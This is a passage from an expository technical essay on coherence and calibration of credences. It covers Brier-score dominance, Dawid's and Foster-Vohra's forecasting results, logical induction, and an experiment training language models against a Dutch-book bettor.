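| 0.4 | "Open" and "closed", other ten doors | 10 of 20 |

Of the statements with credence 0.8, 80% are true. Of the 30 with credence 0.4, 12 (40%) are true. The robot is perfectly calibrated, but its credences add up to 1.2 or 0.8 at every door, so a bettor could win 0.1 per unit staked from it each time.

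Calibration limits incoherence on average. If a list contains every claim together with its negation, exactly half the statements are true, so calibrated credences must average 0.5, and the two credences in each pair must add up to 1 on average. A calibration test will therefore detect a robot whose credences add up to more than 1 in every pair, but not one whose errors cancel out across pairs.

### Better in every possible world

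Although incoherence is compatible with calibration, it always costs accuracy. For the Brier score, the result is:

If an agent's credences in a finite list of claims are incoherent, some coherent credences score better in every possible world. If they are coherent, no other credences score at least as well in every world.

De Finetti published this result in 1974. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule.

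The proof uses the same geometry as the Dutch-book theorem. Let q be the point for the agent's credences, w the point for a possible world, and C the shape formed by all the coherent points, with the worlds at its corners. Adding up the Brier scores of all the claims gives the squared distance from q to w. Let π be the point of C nearest to q. Then for every world w,

> |q − w|² = |q − π|² + |π − w|² + 2(q − π)·(π − w).

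The last term cannot be negative. If it were, the lines from π to q and from π to w would meet at less than 90 degrees, and a short step from π towards w would lead closer to q. That step would stay inside C, because C contains the straight line between any two of its points, so π would not be the nearest point after all. Therefore

> |π − w|² ≤ |q − w|² − |q − π|².

Moving from q to π improves the score in every world by at least the square of the distance moved.

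The second half of the theorem follows from propriety. Coherent credences match some probability distribution, and under that distribution they have a lower expected score than any others. Different credences that scored at least as well in every world would have an expected score at least as low, which is impossible.

Predd and colleagues give an example in which one event includes another. In a version of it about a door, a robot has credence 0.95 that the door is wide open and 0.55 that it is open at all. These credences are incoherent because a wide-open door is also open. The table compares their total Brier score with those of two coherent alternatives.

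| State of the door | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide open | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Open, but not wide | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| Closed | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.17 |

The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 and 0.75, but both alternatives do better than the original credences in every row. Neither alternative is better than the other in every row, because 0.6 and 0.9 do better than 0.75 and 0.75 only if the door is partly open. The robot therefore has a reason to abandon its original credences whatever the state of the door, but it needs evidence about the door to choose a replacement.

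Philosophers use the theorem to argue for coherence without relying on betting. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) gives the usual reasoning, which is that incoherent credences are objectionable because a coherent alternative is more accurate however the world turns out, and coherent credences never have this defect. Predd and colleagues assumed that the total penalty is the sum of a separate score for each claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker assumptions are enough.

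The change that improves accuracy can make calibration worse. At the 20 doors, the nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3 for the first ten doors and 0.5 and 0.5 for the others. The average Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21. But 80% of the statements with credence 0.7 are true, and only 20% of those with credence 0.3, so the robot is no longer calibrated.

This happens because the Brier score also rewards credences that separate true statements from false ones. The robot had given 0.4 both to "closed" at doors that were mostly open and to statements on which it had no view. The new credences, 0.3 and 0.5, separate these cases. The gain from doing so (0.015) is larger than the new calibration error (0.005).

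### Two authors and one model

The theorem gives developers a reason to remove incoherence, but ordinary training may create it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that this can happen when a model is trained to predict text by writers who disagree.

Suppose two authors write equally often. One always asserts p and the other always denies it. The first uses a formal style in 80% of texts and an informal one in 20%, while the second does the reverse. After a formal introduction, there is an 80% chance that the first author is writing, so a perfect predictor gives p a probability of 0.8. After an informal one, it gives 0.2. In general, if the authors use the formal style with probabilities (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the model's credences in p are

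> (1 + ρ)/2 in the formal style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the informal style.

The credences are coherent within each style, since p and its negation get 0.8 and 0.2 in one style and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. But a bettor who can choose the style can sell the model a bet on p at 0.8 and buy one from it at 0.2. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.6, or ρ in general, whether or not p is true. More data or a larger model would not prevent this, because the model already predicts its training text as well as possible.

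In their simulated societies, Betz and Richardson also traced contradictions to disagreement between authors. Majority opinions conflicted in their example even though the underlying credences could be coherent, whereas in Dragonevskiy's example the credences themselves conflict, but only across contexts.

One can object that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about p. A model that imitates authors should change its answer with the style, but an assistant should not. The two roles do conflict, but the reply does not show that this conflict causes the contradictions found in deployed assistants, which have had further training and may contradict themselves for other reasons.

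### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured how much a bettor could win from four instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The bettor could combine only two or three logically related claims at a time. This restriction keeps the calculation manageable because checking a whole body of credences for coherence is NP-complete.

Within one question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, below the 0.05 level at which Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project. But when the same proposition appeared as a Russian yes-or-no question and as an English true-or-false question, the average profit was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.064 for the 7-billion one. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but not about mountain heights or river lengths.

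Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on true and false facts, with an added penalty equal to the profit of the best available bettor. If the two formats gave a proposition different credences, this profit was half the difference. A second experiment added a calibration term, the Brier score on statements Dragonevskiy knew to be true or false. The results are averages over several runs. "Chains" are questions that require combining comparisons, such as inferring that A is taller than C from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C."

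| Training | Runs | Profit, negation | Profit, two formats | Facts right | Chains right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Facts | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Facts and bettor | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts, bettor and calibration | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

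The bettor reduced errors on negation more than a hundredfold compared with training on facts alone. But in two of the four runs the model collapsed and answered the chain questions no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, and a bettor who relies on logic alone can't win anything from either. The model either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

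With the calibration term, eight of ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The second experiment also gave the bettor's penalty less weight and kept the best version of the model from each run. The lower weight was probably not essential, since four runs with the original weight and the calibration term reached 95.1% on chains. Keeping the best version may have helped, because if a model collapses late in a run, an earlier version can be used instead.

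Dragonevskiy also trained the model with the calibration term but no bettor. This reduced the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118, as expected, because pushing the credence in a true claim towards 1 and the credence in its negation towards 0 also pushes their sum towards 1. It did not reduce the profit between formats, which was 0.137. The bettor was therefore needed to make the formats agree, while the calibration term was needed to make the agreed credences match the facts.

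Correcting the untrained model's credences afterwards was less effective. Moving them to the nearest coherent values raised accuracy on pairs of claims and negations from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on pairs of paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%. This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which concerns the Brier score, not the number of right answers. Suppose a model gives credences of 0.6 and 0.2 to two wordings of a true claim. Replacing both with their average, 0.4, lowers the total Brier score from 0.80 to 0.72. But if a credence above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model now gets both wordings wrong instead of one.

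In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, training reduced the bettor's profits from 0.126 to 0.005 even on a wording of "not" that the training examples did not include. In another experiment, a small network replaced the exact bettor and had to find profitable bets itself. Half the available bets were decoys based on false logical relations, but the network learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine ones. The model it trained became about as coherent as the one trained with the exact bettor.

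Results were less reliable for the models with 7 billion parameters. Profits from negation fell to zero, but one of four runs got only 51% of facts right. A follow-up with different weights on the two penalties produced four successful runs, too few to establish how often training fails at this size.

A model can pass many consistency tests without knowing anything if its credences are extreme. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit of only 0.0001, but for every type of question, at least 90% of its credences were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. A model that answers "yes" with certainty to everything is consistent on paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons, and fails only on negation. Another model, SmolLM3, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, so training does not inevitably produce extreme confidence.

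Dragonevskiy accepts that training against a bettor does not prevent factual errors. A model with a consistent flat-Earth theory would lose nothing to a bettor who knew only logic. Information about the Earth enters training through the labelled facts and the calibration term.

### A forecaster who expects to be calibrated

Facts can also reach a forecaster one at a time, as the events it predicts turn out one way or the other. Dawid studied a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for each day and learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. To test the forecasts, we pick a set of days by any rule that decides whether to include a day before its weather is known. One such rule is "include every day with a forecast close to 0.3". Dawid proved:

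A coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, in every such set with infinitely many days, the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast shrinks to zero.

This is because a coherent forecaster expects no error on average. Suppose rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0, and the error is the outcome minus the forecast. Each day, given everything that has happened so far, the forecaster's expected value for the error is zero. The errors then behave like winnings in a fair game, and their average tends to zero.

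The theorem concerns the forecaster's expectations and does not guarantee that the forecasts will be calibrated. Kadane's forecaster of rain on odd-numbered days is also certain of being calibrated, and is wrong. Dawid thought this counted against coherence as an ideal. Suppose the temperature exceeds the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days. The sensible response is to adjust later forecasts, but a coherent forecaster has already taken the whole record into account in each forecast, so any further adjustment would be incoherent. Kadane replied that no human could be such a forecaster, because it would require deciding in advance how to respond to every possible record.

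Dawid's result requires forecasters to learn the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that without this feedback, forecasters who consider a set of events interchangeable expect to be calibrated on them only if they also consider the events independent. Someone who answers 100 quiz questions without seeing any solutions can therefore coherently suspect that they are overconfident.

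Dawid also describes a case in which the forecaster's expectation comes true. Suppose the forecaster thinks that it rains with some fixed but unknown probability and initially considers every value equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is

> (r + 1)/(n + 2).

This gives 0.75 after 8 rainy days out of 10, and about 0.80 after 800 out of 1,000. If the share of rainy days approaches a fixed value, the forecasts approach the same value and are calibrated in the long run. Kadane's forecaster sees the same weather but cannot learn from it, because every other pattern started with a probability of zero. Evidence therefore helps only if the initial credences give some probability to what it shows.

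Even this forecaster can miss a simple pattern. If it rains every second day, the forecasts approach 0.5, which is calibrated over all days. But it never rains the day after a rainy day. Dawid's theorem allows tests on subsets like this one, and these tests can reveal a failure that an overall test misses.

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated no matter what happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can be. Suppose an opponent who knows the forecaster's method makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. It then rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one, so the forecaster cannot be calibrated. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects tests based on long-run frequency and proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This avoids the conflict between coherence and calibration, but Kadane's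 forecaster then counts as well calibrated too.

### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

The opponent wins only by knowing each forecast in advance. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can prevent this by making random choices. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but not the next random choice, so the forecaster can bring the long-run calibration error as close to zero as desired, whatever the weather.

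A simplified version that Foster published a year later works like this:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each one, keep a running total of the rainy days so far minus the number that the forecast implied. A positive total means that this forecast has been too low.
2. If any forecast has a total of zero, use it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.
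4. Choose between the two at random, giving more weight to the one with the smaller total.

Suppose the total is +3 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.5. The forecaster states 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. Rain and dry weather then have almost the same expected effect on the overall error, so the opponent gains little by choosing between them. Spacing the possible forecasts more closely reduces the remaining error.

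The procedure uses no knowledge of meteorology, so a good calibration record is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the weather. Dawid had already noted that someone who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated.

The usual reply is that forecasts should be informative as well as calibrated, and a proper score rewards both. Later procedures can also use information from another forecaster. In the long run, they score at least as well as that forecaster would with its calibration error removed. But like Foster and Vohra's, they must be given each outcome after making the forecast.

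### Prices, traders and proofs

In mathematics, a reasoner can learn outcomes by proving them, so it needs a weaker standard than coherence, which requires a form of logical omniscience. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π, even without calculating it. A bettor who had looked up the digit could make a Dutch book against anyone less certain.

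Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, require only that no efficient betting strategy can win without limit. Their model is a market that runs day by day:

1. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a credence.
2. A separate program publishes theorems as it proves them. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
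3. Traders look at the prices and buy or sell shares. Each trader is a program whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
4. The holdings of each trader get a value in every "plausible world", which is an assignment of truth values that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far.
5. A trader exploits the market if its losses in plausible worlds never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

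A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the sentence is proved, the trader might lose everything it has paid. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit, while it could never have lost more than it paid before the proof.

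Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in p at 20 cents each and ten in q at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the program then proves "p or q", at least one set of ten shares is worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead without needing to know which sentence is true.

The requirement that orders vary continuously with price makes it possible to price self-referential sentences. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was at or above 50 cents, they would trade at every price. If a trader's orders vary continuously, it can't switch from buying to selling without a price at which it does neither.

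Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to build a logical inductor. Their program lists all the efficient traders, gives each several versions with different limits on its losses, and combines them into one large trader in which later ones carry less weight. Each day it searches for prices that limit the combined trader's gain to $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on, which keeps its total gains below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

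### What holds only in the limit

The results about coherence, calibration and self-trust describe what happens as time goes to infinity and guarantee nothing about a particular day. The reasoner could set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount from one bad day.

| Property | What Garrabrant and colleagues prove | What can happen before the limit |
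|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Prices converge to a coherent probability distribution, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that can be refuted | Prices can break any law of probability |
| Calibration | Among provable or refutable sentences priced near 0.8, the share of true ones tends to about 0.8, if it settles down at all | The record can look poor for a long time |
| Self-trust | The gap between today's prices and the prices the reasoner expects to set later tends to zero | The reasoner can expect to change its mind in a predictable direction |

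Some approximate coherence does arrive early. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a trader can easily write down the three claims about its output on each input n. Once n is large enough, the day-n prices of the three claims for input n must add up to nearly 1, even if running the program would take far longer than n days. Similarly, the reasoner learns to give high prices to an easily listed sequence of theorems long before their proofs appear. But both results are guaranteed only for large enough n, and there is no computable bound on how large n has to be.

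Calibration can also fail when the truth of many sentences depends on one unpredictable fact. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether the sentences in a group are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence, but partway through a group of a billion true sentences, the reasoner will look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error tends to zero on any sequence where traders can work out each answer before the reasoner prices the next sentence. They also note that a reasoner can easily fake calibration alone by giving 80% to statements it is sure of, which raises the share of true statements at that level. Their theorems therefore cover bias in any subset that a trader could efficiently pick out from the prices.

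The self-trust result is a weaker, probabilistic counterpart of the principle Bp → p that causes trouble in Löb's theorem. If the reasoner learns that it will later give a sentence a credence above 0.95, its credence in that sentence is now at least about 0.95. The result leaves a small margin around the threshold, and the reasoner can still distrust its later self about paradoxical sentences. For sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows, much as the credence in a similar sentence settled at exactly 0.5 in Christiano and colleagues' work.

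Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program runs far too slowly to use as a forecaster and does not choose which questions to work on. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can run but that has guided the design of practical methods.

### Why settled outcomes matter

Suppose the program that publishes theorems never published anything about arithmetic. Then "1 + 1 = 2" would always be false in some plausible worlds. The trader who bought a share in that sentence every day would face unlimited losses in those worlds, so it would not exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for a sentence that is never proved or refuted converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so without the proofs the inductor would never become certain that 1 + 1 = 2.

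A consistency penalty leaves a model in the same position. It applies only to losses that occur in every possible world, and consistency alone never rules out any of those worlds. Settled outcomes do, so credences that previously incurred no penalty can now lose money in every world that remains. The settled outcomes were labelled facts in Dragonevskiy's experiments and the weather in Dawid's setting. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a logical inductor could learn from a webcam in the same way as from proofs.

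Consistency then determines how many other questions each outcome settles. If 100 yes-or-no questions are unrelated, as they are for contrast-consistent search, settling one leaves the other 99 as open as before. But if they form a chain in which each "yes" implies the next, only 101 sets of answers are consistent, and learning that the first answer is "yes" means the other 99 are "yes" too.
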